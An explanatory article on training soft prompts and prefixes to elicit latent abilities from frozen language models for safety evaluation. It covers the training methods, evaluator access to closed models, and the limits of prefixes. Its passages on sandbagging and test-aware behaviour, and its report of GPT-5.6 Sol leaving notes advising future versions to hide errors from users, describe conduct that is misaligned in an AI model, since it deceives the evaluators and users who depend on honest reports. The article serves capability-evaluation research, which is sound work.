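# Soft prompts and prefix tuning as a way to elicit a language model's abilities

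## What soft prompts are and why evaluators train them

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that a researcher puts before a language model's input to steer the model towards a task. The researcher finds the vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce the model's error on a set of examples. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change, so the model is called frozen.

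Engineers first wanted soft prompts because fine-tuning, which means training a model's weights further on a particular task, produces a new copy of the whole model for every task. Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, note that storing and serving all those copies becomes impractical as models grow. A soft prompt is a small file, and one frozen model can work with any number of them. Safety evaluators have since adopted the method to find out what a model can do, including things it does not do when simply asked. A trained soft prompt may bring out an ability that ordinary prompts miss.

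### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding, a vector stored as a row in a table. In a large model, an embedding has thousands of numbers, learned during training along with the rest of the weights. After the lookup, the model's layers work only on the vectors, multiplying and adding.

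This is why a model will accept a vector that matches no word. The embedding table is one way to produce vectors of the right length, and no later step checks whether a vector came from it. Anyone who can run the model's code can skip the lookup and supply other numbers. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, describes soft prompts as embeddings that go directly to the model and bypass token IDs. A vector picked at random would probably do nothing useful, so evaluators train the vectors.

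Lester and Constant use the example review "This movie was amazing!", which we assume the tokenizer splits into five tokens. E(movie) is the embedding of "movie", and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are three trained vectors.

| Input | Vectors that enter the first layer |
|---|---|
| The review alone | E(This) E(movie) E(was) E(amazing) E(!) |
| Soft prompt, then the review | p₁ p₂ p₃ E(This) E(movie) E(was) E(amazing) E(!) |

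Suppose also that the model is a base model, which has been pretrained on a large body of text but has had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. A base model continues whatever text it gets. Given only the review, it will probably produce more review, perhaps "I saw it twice." A user who wants a verdict can put a question before the review, such as "Is the following movie review positive or negative?" This question adds about nine embeddings from the table.

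The soft prompt does the same job with three vectors, p₁, p₂ and p₃, trained on reviews with known verdicts. The review's five embeddings are unchanged, but the model computes each position's result partly from the positions before it, through a mechanism called attention, so the three vectors affect everything that follows. If the training worked, the most probable next token is now "positive", whereas without the vectors the model goes back to writing reviews. If the review is "This movie was dreadful!" instead, the same vectors should produce "negative", because they specify the task and not the answer.

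Nordby explains the effect in terms of probability. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far, and every extra token is a further condition on that probability. Word embeddings are trained to predict text in general, so they tend to carry less information about any one task than vectors trained for that task alone. Lester and Constant report good results with a soft prompt of only five vectors, or about 20,000 trained numbers, on T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights.

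### Elicitation and latent ability

Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. If a model looks very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may add safeguards, such as making it decline certain requests from the public. The developer has no reason to guard against an ability that the evaluators missed.

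Elicitation is the attempt to get a model to perform a task as well as it can. A latent ability is one that the model has but does not show under the prompts tried so far. An ability can therefore stop being latent when someone finds a better prompt, even though the model has not changed.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets a stricter standard. There, elicitation is a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might do at a task once it is in use. The post describes an evaluation in four steps:

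- choose a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) a model inserts into a company's code
- build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one
- elicit the model's best performance on the proxy
- extrapolate from that result to the original risk.

If the elicitation is weak, the proxy score is not an upper bound, and the extrapolation starts too low.

Nordby points out that a working prompt shows that a model has an ability, but a failed prompt does not show that the ability is missing, because a different prompt might have worked. For example, a base model might score 25% on four-option chemistry questions, the same as guessing. It may know no chemistry, or it may be continuing the exam paper with more questions and would do far better if each question ended with "Answer:". An evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone. More failed prompts make it more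 likely that the ability is missing, especially if the same kind of search has found similar abilities in other models, but some prompts always remain untried.

Redwood Research lists several reasons why a model may underperform when an evaluator prompts it. The model may be averse to harmful tasks, even in a "helpful-only" version that its developer has trained to go along with any request. It may imitate people where imitation is a poor strategy. For example, when asked to fool a probe that detects harmful behavior, it may write what a person would write instead of working out what would get past the probe. Or it may be sandbagging, which means strategically underperforming to look safer than it is.

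People disagree about how seriously to take sandbagging. The Redwood Research post expresses doubt that the models of the time were capable of targeted sandbagging. More recently, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors from users. It also mentions earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, showing that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Neither finding shows a model hiding an ability from an evaluator, but both make it harder to assume that a model's answers to plain questions show everything it can do.

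### What the evaluator can change

An evaluator who wants to look harder has five main methods. What separates them in practice is white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and gradients as well as its outputs. (A gradient records, for each number in a computation, how the error would change if that number moved slightly.) In rough order of the access they need, the methods are:

- Worded prompts. The evaluator sends text and gets text back. Only the wording of the input changes.
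- Soft prompts. The evaluator needs gradients that reach back to the input, and a way to insert vectors there. The vectors at the input change and the weights do not.
- Prefixes. In prefix tuning the evaluator trains extra vectors that the attention in every layer can read, so the method needs a way into each layer. The weights still do not change, but the trained numbers now act inside the network.
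- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The evaluator trains small matrices and adds them to selected weight matrices, which changes what those parts of the model compute.
- Full fine-tuning. Every weight can change, and the evaluator ends up with a different model of the same size.

Moving from worded prompts to any other method requires the largest increase in access. An evaluator who can train a soft prompt already has most of what LoRA requires, so the choice between them usually depends on what the result would mean. Fine-tuning can also be available when soft prompts are not. A developer could offer a service that lets outsiders fine-tune a model by uploading examples, without access to the weights or any way to insert a vector.

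Nordby prefers soft prompts because LoRA modifies the model's internal operation and may introduce an ability the model did not have before. He objects to prefix tuning for the same reason, since it acts on the internal layers. Redwood Research, by contrast, counts a soft prompt among the things that fine-tuning can optimize. This view has some merit because a soft prompt, though it leaves the model intact, is still trained on examples, which carry information. The worry that an evaluator has taught the model something therefore applies to soft prompts too, though training 20,000 numbers leaves much less room for this than training 11 billion.

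The other reasons to use soft prompts are largely practical. The search is automatic, so no one has to guess the right wording. Lester and Constant write of condensing thousands or millions of examples into one prompt, while limits on input length at the time typically kept text prompts below 50 examples. The same procedure also runs on many models. Nordby used one set of training settings for tasks as different as repeating a string, finding a path across a grid and predicting chess moves. He concedes that these settings were not the best for every model and task, so differences between models in his results could partly reflect how well the settings suited each one.

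Training a soft prompt adjusts few numbers but still takes compute, because every training step runs the whole model forwards and carries the gradients back through it. It also needs a training signal that rewards good performance. Redwood Research doubts that one will always be available, because a model may do a task best by some inhuman strategy, in which case training it to match human demonstrations would understate its ability. Learning from examples may also take more of them than the evaluator has.

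### Who has white-box access in 2026

Developers have white-box access to their own models, and everyone has it for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Nordby, an independent researcher, ran all his experiments on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, using small open models such as the Pythia suite and TinyLlama. He argues that soft prompts are not a realistic tool for attackers, because using them requires access to the model's parameters and input embeddings. This argument holds for closed models but not for open-weight ones.

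Outsiders depend on agreements for access to closed models, and the public terms are often vague about whether that access includes gradients. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute use new models before and after release, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. But "access to a model" can mean only the ability to send it prompts. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports results that include a 90% success rate on non-expert cyber tasks. Evaluators can get results of this kind with prompts and tools alone. These accounts show that government institutes get early access, but they do not establish that the institutes can train a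 soft prompt on a closed model.

The pledges of September 2026 seemed to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". According to the passages quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and training pipelines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same", as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported. Research staff at such a company can run gradients through its models, so the pledge, read literally, might let evaluators train soft prompts.

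The terms that followed are narrower, or at least less clear. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team has six people and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The access excludes model architecture, which probably rules out giving METR the weights and the code to run them, since those would reveal the architecture. Anthropic could still build a tool that trains a soft prompt on METR's data and returns only the scores, but it has not announced one.

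OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its general statement, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes it, offers "model checkpoints" and source code according to what each evaluation needs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, so the phrase could cover white-box work. The specific terms mostly describe something less:

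- METR may sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and carry out elicitation experiments, according to the terms quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Apollo may send queries to intermediate checkpoints, UA.News reports, and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility.
- Goodfire will analyze model internals, which comes closest to white-box access, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

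Sampling and queries are enough to test worded prompts, but training a soft prompt normally requires gradients. Outside researchers have complained that OpenAI's AI safety program falls short of Altman's pledge, but the complaints in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) are about contact with employees and access to internal messages. OpenAI told the broadcaster that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside researchers over time. Until the program's terms mention gradients, an outside evaluator who wants a soft-prompt search on a closed model has to negotiate for it separately or ask the developer to run it.

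## How soft prompts and prefixes are trained

An evaluator who has a frozen model, access to its gradients and a few hundred examples can train a soft prompt with a short program. The simplest version is prompt tuning, which trains vectors at the input layer only. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced it using Google's T5 models in five sizes, from 77 million to 11 billion weights.

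### Prompt tuning step by step

In the steps below, S is the soft prompt, a table with one vector per row. Each vector has as many numbers as one of the model's embeddings, a number called the model's width. X is the input text, E(X) is the table of its embeddings, and Y is the correct answer.

1. Choose how many vectors S will have. Lester and colleagues used 100 unless they were testing other lengths.
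2. Choose starting values for S. These can be random numbers, the embeddings of common words, or the embeddings of the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative".
3. Take a batch of training examples and, for each one, form Z = [S; E(X)]. The semicolon means that the rows of S go on top of the rows of E(X), so three vectors and a five-token review give a table of eight rows.
4. Run the frozen model on Z and read off the probability it assigns to each token of Y.
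5. Compute the loss, a number that falls as the correct answer becomes more probable.
6. Send the gradient of the loss back through the model to S, and change S slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Leave the model's weights as they were.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with new batches. Lester and colleagues did this 30,000 times, with 32 examples in each batch.
8. Test the finished prompt on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in the training.

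The loss is usually an average over the tokens of the answer:

L(S) = −(1/|Y|) Σ log p(yₜ | Z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here |Y| is the number of tokens in the answer and yₜ is the token at position t. If the answer is the single token "positive", the loss is 1.61 when the model gives it a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. The loss excludes the tokens of the review because the task is to judge the review, not to predict its wording.

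Step 6 updates S using the rule S ← S − η ∂L/∂S, where the learning rate, η, sets how far S moves. In practice, an optimizer such as Adam also uses the gradients from earlier steps to adjust the change to each number in S.

Step 8 is easy to get slightly wrong. Lester and colleagues saved several versions of each prompt during training and chose the one that scored best on a development set. They then reported scores on that same set, which slightly inflates the results. Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *PEFT-Bench*, a comparison of seven training methods, by using a tenth of the training data to choose a version and testing it on other examples.

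### Prefix tuning

Prefix tuning works inside the attention mechanism. In each layer, attention computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. To update a position, the layer compares that position's query with the keys of the positions it can read, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and averages the values with those weights.

A soft prompt influences this only indirectly. The first layer computes keys and values from S with its frozen matrices, and every later layer computes its own from the output of the layer below. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, skip the computation and train the keys and values themselves, separately for each layer. For a query q, the attention in one layer becomes:

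softmax(q [K_P; K]ᵀ / √m) [V_P; V]

K and V are the keys and values that the model computes from the text, K_P and V_P are the trained keys and values, and m is the length of a key. Softmax turns the matches into weights. The text positions attend to the prefix as they would to earlier text, although no text produced it.

The rest of the training loop is the same as in prompt tuning. The evaluator chooses the number of prefix positions and their starting values, runs the frozen model, computes the loss on the answer, and backpropagates the gradient to K_P and V_P in every layer. Li and Liang used ten positions by default and made ten passes through the training data. Their tasks included turning a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence.

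In the original prefix-tuning experiments, training the prefix directly gave results that depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values. The experiments therefore trained a smaller table, P′, together with a feed-forward network (a few layers of multiplication and addition, with no attention). P′ has one row for each prefix position, but each row has only 512 numbers. The network expands each row into the keys and values for all the layers. Gradient descent changes P′ and the network together, and after training the evaluator saves the keys and values and discards the network. The method probably helps because the network makes the values for different layers change together.

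### P-tuning and P-tuning v2

P-tuning is closer to prompt tuning. In *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) put trained vectors at the input layer but spread them through a template. To get the capital of Britain from a model that continues text, they would place three vectors before "Britain" and three after it, then read the model's next token.

"GPT Understands, Too" gives two reasons for generating the prompt vectors with a small network. The first is that word embeddings sit far apart after pretraining, so vectors that start from random values and move in small steps can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. The second is that the researchers thought the vectors should depend on one another, as words in a sentence do. Their network was an LSTM, which processes a sequence in order, followed by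 a feed-forward network. They kept the model frozen in their fact-recall tests. On SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, they trained the model's weights along with the prompt, so the prompt's effect on those scores can't be separated from that of the new weights.

*P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) is closer to prefix tuning because it puts trained vectors in every layer. Liu, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this idea was not new, and they adapted the method to classification and word labeling. They found that the feed-forward network was optional, since it helped on some datasets but had no effect or did slight harm on others.

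They also replaced the model's next-token output with a new classification layer trained alongside the prompt, which is a problem for elicitation. A good score may come partly from the new layer, and it doesn't show that the model would give the answer in words. In their comparison on four tasks, keeping the model's own word output lowered scores by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, so an evaluator can leave out the new layer with little loss in score.

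| Method | Position of the trained vectors | Source of the vectors during training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | First layer, before the input | Trained directly |
| P-tuning | First layer, around the input | LSTM and feed-forward network |
| P-tuning v2 | Every layer | Direct or feed-forward network, depending on the task |
| Prefix tuning | Every layer | Feed-forward network |

### Conditional soft prompts

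An ordinary soft prompt is the same for every example. Nordby wanted prompts that vary with the task's conditions, such as the Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength) of the players in a chess game. In a conditional soft prompt, a separate small network produces each vector from the conditions, which are given as numbers. The vectors then enter the model in the usual way. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 units, and training changes only these networks.

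The evaluator can then enter a different rating at test time without retraining. Nordby notes that an ordinary soft prompt plus a few words stating the conditions could often achieve the same result. The advantage is mostly convenience, because nobody has to work out how to write the conditions as text.

### Size, memory and computation

In a model with 7 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, ten input vectors contain 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 numbers. A ten-position prefix has a key and a value for each position at every layer, so it contains 10 × 32 × 2 × 4,096, or about 2.6 million numbers.

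The helper networks are larger than the soft prompts and prefixes they produce. If the last hidden layer of the prefix's stabilizing network has 512 units, the network's final matrix alone has 512 × 262,144 numbers, about 134 million. A conditional soft prompt with two conditions needs about 529,000 numbers for each vector.

Adam keeps two running averages for every number it trains. The last column assumes four bytes for each average.

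| What the program trains | Trained numbers | Share of 7 billion | Memory for Adam's averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten input vectors | 40,960 | 0.0006% | 0.3 MB |
| Ten-position prefix | 2.6 million | 0.04% | 21 MB |
| Ten conditional vectors | 5.3 million | 0.08% | 42 MB |
| Ten-position prefix with its network | 134 million | 1.9% | 1.1 GB |
| All the weights | 7 billion | 100% | 56 GB |

Full fine-tuning also stores a gradient for every weight, which takes another 28 GB at four bytes each. A frozen model needs neither, and its weights fit in 14 GB at two bytes each. This would leave about 10 GB free on a 24 GB consumer card like Nordby's.

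The prefix figure holds only if keys and values are as wide as the model, and in many newer models they are narrower. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts for a version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with 24 layers and a width of 2,880. Its keys and values have only 512 numbers each. Ten prefix positions in this model would take about 246,000 numbers, which is 8.5 times as many as ten input vectors, compared with 64 times as many in the 7-billion-weight example.

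Computation falls much less than memory. The soft prompt enters before the first layer and the loss appears after the last one, so each step still has to go through the whole model in both directions. If h₁ to h₃₂ are the outputs of the layers, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for S:

∂L/∂S = ∂L/∂h₃₂ · ∂h₃₂/∂h₃₁ · … · ∂h₂/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂S

Every layer contributes a factor to the gradient, so leaving one out would give the wrong direction for the update. The program also has to store results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, so long inputs take a lot of memory even when the soft prompt is tiny.

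In ordinary fine-tuning, the backward pass computes one gradient for each layer's input and another for its weights, and each takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Freezing the weights makes the weight gradients unnecessary, which saves roughly a third of the total computation. Li and Liang's reported timings fit this estimate. A pass through 22,000 examples took about 0.2 hours with prefix tuning and 0.3 hours with fine-tuning.

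A trained soft prompt also lengthens every input, which *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, lists as a drawback. This slows the model only slightly when the input is already long. Zhang and colleagues added 256 vectors to inputs of about 20,000 tokens, which reduced the model's output speed by at most 1.5%.

### Where the training signal comes from

The simplest training signal is a set of correct demonstrations, each pairing an input with the right answer. The SuperGLUE training sets that Lester and colleagues used range from 250 examples to about 100,000. For some tasks, the data already contains the answers. In a recorded chess game, for example, the correct continuation is whatever move the player made next.

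Training examples can also come from a teacher, a model that already does the task well. Zhang and colleagues used models that had received reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) as teachers for the same models before that training. They collected the teachers' responses, kept those that passed an automatic check, and trained soft prompts to make the earlier models produce them. In 22 of 23 settings, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

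This worked even for long agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to take many actions in a row. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, one prompt raised the earlier model's success rate from 24.9% to 45.7%, slightly above its teacher's 44.1%. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the saved version of each prompt that scored best on the test itself. In another pair, the earlier model also received the teacher's guesses about where the bugs were.

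The teacher's responses don't all have to be correct. On a math task, training on only correct responses recovered 96% of the gain, and training on a set that was 69% correct recovered 91%.

A reward is the natural choice when someone can score an attempt but can't write out the ideal one. The program can't carry a gradient straight from the score to S, because the model picks its tokens by sampling and the score does not change smoothly with them. It has to estimate the gradient from many attempts. A standard estimate is the average of:

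(R − b) ∂log p(Y | Z)/∂S

Here Y is the model's attempt, R is its score and b is the average score in the batch. Attempts that beat the average become more probable. If every attempt fails, R equals b each time and the gradient is zero. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 0.6% chance of containing a success, so S hardly ever changes. Reward training is therefore weakest on abilities the model almost never shows, which is the case an evaluator worries about most. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2026 project, Hypertune, that trains prefixes directly with reinforcement learning.

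Nordby avoids explicit rewards by conditioning the prompt on the outcome of each attempt. In a pathfinding task, the training routes include wasteful ones, and the conditional prompt receives the number of wasted and invalid moves in each. An evaluator can then request an efficient route by setting both numbers to zero. The method needs recorded attempts with known outcomes, and it may not work for outcomes better than any in the records.

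All of these signals may be unavailable for the tasks that matter most for safety. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could break into a well-defended company network. There is no reference answer, so the program has no Y whose probability it could raise. Experts could write demonstrations, but each may need hundreds of steps. A teacher must already have the ability, and a developer testing its strongest model may have no such teacher. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues always studied the model from before reinforcement learning. Rewards only work if success can be checked reliably and the model sometimes succeeds, and a single score at the end does not show which steps were good.

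If the hard task provides no usable training signal, the evaluator can train the prompt on an easier task with known answers and hope that it also works on the hard one. If it doesn't, a low score on the hard task is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### How training goes wrong

The learning rate is the setting most likely to spoil a training run. Lester and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.5 and chose 0.3, which is 300 times the rate they used to fine-tune the same models. Lester and Constant single out this large rate as important for good results. Zhang and colleagues started at 0.01 with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Belanec and colleagues also used AdamW, but with a single rate of 0.00005 for the methods in their benchmark. The best rate depends on the model and on how large the numbers in its embeddings are, so this lower rate doesn't prove that Belanec and colleagues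 undertrained their soft prompts, but using the same rate for different methods favors the ones it suits.

The starting values of a soft prompt or prefix matter most when the model is small or there are few training examples. In the smaller T5 models, prompts initialized with the embeddings of the possible answers did best and randomly initialized prompts did worst, but the difference disappeared at 11 billion parameters. Li and Liang found that random initialization gave low and erratic scores when there was little training data. Initializing with real words worked better, even when the words were irrelevant to the task, such as "elephant".

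There is no best length for all tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's gain in math each length recovered:

| Vectors in the soft prompt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51% |
| 8 | 74% |
| 32 | 90% |
| 256 | 93% |
| 512 | 88% |

The drop at 512 may come from overfitting, in which a prompt fits quirks of the training examples. Li and Liang saw signs of this in prefixes longer than ten positions for describing tables and 200 for summarizing news articles. Beyond those lengths, the training loss kept falling but test scores got slightly worse.

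Training can also be slow. On a set of yes-or-no questions with the largest T5 model, Lester and colleagues needed about 21 minutes to train one vector and almost four hours to train 100, using 16 of Google's AI chips. More training does not always produce a better prompt. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, the prompt recovered 93% of the teacher's gain at update 180 but only 86% by the end. An evaluator who tested only the final version would understate the best result from that run.

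Two runs with identical settings can still differ because of the seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. With a large model and plenty of data, the effect is small. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task on the largest T5, and the average score was 90.5, compared with 91.0 for the best prompts. In their results on other models, runs sometimes agreed even though the prompts failed. T5 was originally pretrained to fill gaps marked by special tokens. With prompts trained on that version, the three middle sizes scored 0% on many tasks because they copied pieces of the input or returned nothing instead of giving a valid answer. All three runs at each size gave much the same result. After further training on ordinary text, the models worked reliably with prompts at every size.

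Liu and colleagues ran into a similar failure in their P-tuning v2 experiments on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. Three models with trained vectors at the input layer all scored 50.2%. About half of the questions have no answer, so the models may have replied "no answer" every time. With vectors in every layer and a trained output layer, the same models scored 69.7%, 82.1% and 88.4%.

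## What a soft prompt can and cannot change in a frozen model

A soft prompt can fail because it was trained with a poor learning rate or too few examples. It can also fail because no vectors placed in front of the text can make the frozen model produce the right answers. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) found a strict limit on what a prefix can do inside a single attention layer.

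The limit on prefixes also applies to soft prompts and text prompts. A text prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors all come from the embedding table. An evaluator can turn any soft prompt into a prefix by running the model on it, recording the keys and values that each layer computes, and supplying those directly. The output is the same because, in a model that reads from left to right, later text can't affect these keys and values.

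### One attention layer

Most layers compute attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and the limit applies to each head separately.

To turn a head's match scores into weights, softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. A prefix adds another term to this sum but doesn't change the scores of the text tokens, so all their weights shrink by the same factor. If the prefix takes a share αᵢ of the attention at position i, the weight on text token j goes from Aᵢⱼ to:

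A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

Suppose a head processing "This movie was amazing!" gives a weight of 0.6 to "amazing" and 0.4 to "movie". If a prefix takes half the attention, the weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2. If it takes nine tenths, they fall to 0.06 and 0.04. The ratio stays 3 to 2, so no prefix in this layer can make the head attend more to "movie" than to "amazing". Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the match scores.

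The effect on the head's output follows from this. If tᵢ is the original output and v is the value vector of a one-position prefix, the new output is:

t′ᵢ = αᵢ v + (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ

Suppose the values are single numbers instead of vectors, with 10 for "amazing" and 5 for "movie". The original output is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. A prefix with a value of 2 and half of the attention changes it to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. Petrov and colleagues call this a bias because the prefix pulls every output towards the same vector v. The text affects the strength of the pull, αᵢ, but not v. They checked both formulas on the first layer of LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, and the attention and outputs matched the predictions.

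A longer prefix has more value vectors, so in principle the model could mix them differently for each input. In trained prefixes, the mixture seems to vary little. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-position prefix for GPT-2 to classify the emotion in a text. In the first layer, each prefix position got almost the same share of attention whatever the text was, so the ten positions acted much like one fixed vector. The shares varied more in some other layers. Petrov and colleagues suspect that training is difficult because each prefix vector must both attract attention and supply a useful value. This may also be one reason why longer soft prompts improved math results so little in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

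### Several layers

The limit on relative attention holds only within a layer. The next layer works on outputs that the prefix has already shifted, so its attention can change. Leaving out the feed-forward networks and a scaling factor, the second layer's match score between positions i and j is tᵢᵀHtⱼ, where H combines the frozen query and key matrices. Putting in the shifted outputs gives four terms:

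αᵢαⱼ vᵀHv + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) tᵢᵀHv + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) vᵀHtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The term with vᵀHtⱼ depends on what token j is, so it can raise the score of some tokens above others. In the movie example, the second layer could now attend more to "movie" than to "amazing". But only the last term compares the contents of the two positions with each other, and it still uses the original H, which fine-tuning can change but a prefix can't. Roughly speaking, a prefix can make later layers favor a certain kind of token, but it can't give them a new rule for matching one token with another.

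This argument explains why deep models should be hard to teach with a prefix, but it doesn't prove that it's impossible, because the feed-forward networks between the layers can turn a simple shift into something much more complicated. Petrov and colleagues wrote in their October 2023 draft that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn" tasks that need new attention patterns, but they softened this to "may not be able to" in the published version.

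### Old skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested their ideas on small transformers trained from scratch on number sequences, so they knew which skills each model had. In the clearest test of elicitation, they trained a one-layer model on four tasks: sorting ten numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each, and adding two to each. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model picked one roughly at random and got each task right about a quarter of the time. Adding a one-position prefix trained for a particular task raised the model's accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

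The model could already do all four tasks, and the prefix only had to select one. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention heads prepare all four answers at once, and that the prefix's bias determines which answer the feed-forward network uses. Their plots of the layer's outputs fit this explanation. Without a prefix, the outputs showed no sign of which task the model was about to do, and with prefixes they formed a separate cluster for each task.

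The researchers then tried tasks that the models had never seen:

| What the model had learned | New task | With a prefix | With weight tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| The four tasks, 40 layers | Ascending sort, then add one | 93% | Not reported |
| The four tasks, 4 layers | Count repeats | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |
| English words into German | English words into Spanish | 0.2% | 95% (LoRA) |

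Prefix tuning failed to produce a descending sort in a one-layer model, where the single-layer formula applies directly. The model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and no prefix could reverse that order. Sorting and then adding one worked because the model already had both skills and only had to combine them.

In the counting task, the model replaces each number with how often it appears, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. The model must find other copies of the same number, which none of the four original tasks required. A transformer with two layers and two heads can do this exactly, so the task isn't hard. LoRA succeeded with the same number of trained parameters, so the prefix's failure wasn't simply due to its size.

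However, LoRA changed only the feed-forward networks in this test, so the model did not need new attention matrices to count. Changing what the feed-forward networks passed on to later layers was enough, and the prefix apparently could not make that change.

The translation task tested memory. A four-layer model had memorized the German translations of almost all of 4,921 English words. With a prefix of 66 positions, it then got only about ten Spanish translations right, all of them words, such as "solar", that are the same in both languages. With LoRA, the model learned nearly the whole list in half as many training steps, with slightly fewer trained parameters. This supports Nordby's objection to LoRA but not his objection to prefix tuning, since the prefix taught the model almost nothing.

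In further tests with longer prefixes and deeper models, prefixes of 10, 50 and 100 positions all failed at counting in models of 4, 16 and 32 layers. But the longest prefix reached about 50% in the two deeper models on a closely related task, which sets a number to zero if it appears too few times. This task isn't a combination of the original four either, and Petrov and colleagues concede that combining old skills may not fully explain which tasks a prefix can learn.

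Another result matters more to evaluators. In the 32-layer model, the 50-position prefix failed on adding one and on both kinds of sorting, even though the model had learned all three tasks in pretraining and most of the other prefixes elicited them with close to 100% accuracy. Petrov and colleagues ran this case only once because of the cost, so the failure may have been bad luck. Still, it weakens their suggestion that a model probably lacks a necessary skill if prefix tuning fails, because this model had the skills it needed.

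### Universality theorems

Several researchers have proved theorems that seem to contradict all of this. They show that prompting is universal, meaning that for any function in some broad class, some prompt makes a transformer approximate that function as closely as required.

In the paper that describes the limit, Petrov and colleagues also give a simple example of how this can happen. They design a transformer that receives one trained vector and one word, and replies with one word. The vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary. The entry for "movie" is a number that stands for the reply to "movie", and the transformer's weights are set to find the right entry and output the matching word. With a ten-word vocabulary, the trained vector can select any of the ten billion possible tables of replies, while an ordinary token in its place could select at most ten. The attention never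 has to change, because the designers built it to read whatever table the prompt supplies.

Wang and colleagues (2023) prove a much more general result in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. It covers Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple, L, of the change in the input. For any L and any permitted error ε, there is a transformer that can approximate every such function to within ε, given the right prompt for each.

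One first chooses L and ε, then builds a transformer to suit them, and only then looks for prompts. So the theorem does not cover a transformer that has already been trained. It also does not limit the prompt to a practical length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) also notes that this theorem and several later ones rely on artificial weights designed to make prompt tuning work.

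Wang and colleagues consider a one-layer transformer with fixed weights that meets a few basic conditions. They construct a set of examples that no soft prompt of any length can make it memorize. Two of the examples share a token but need different outputs for it.

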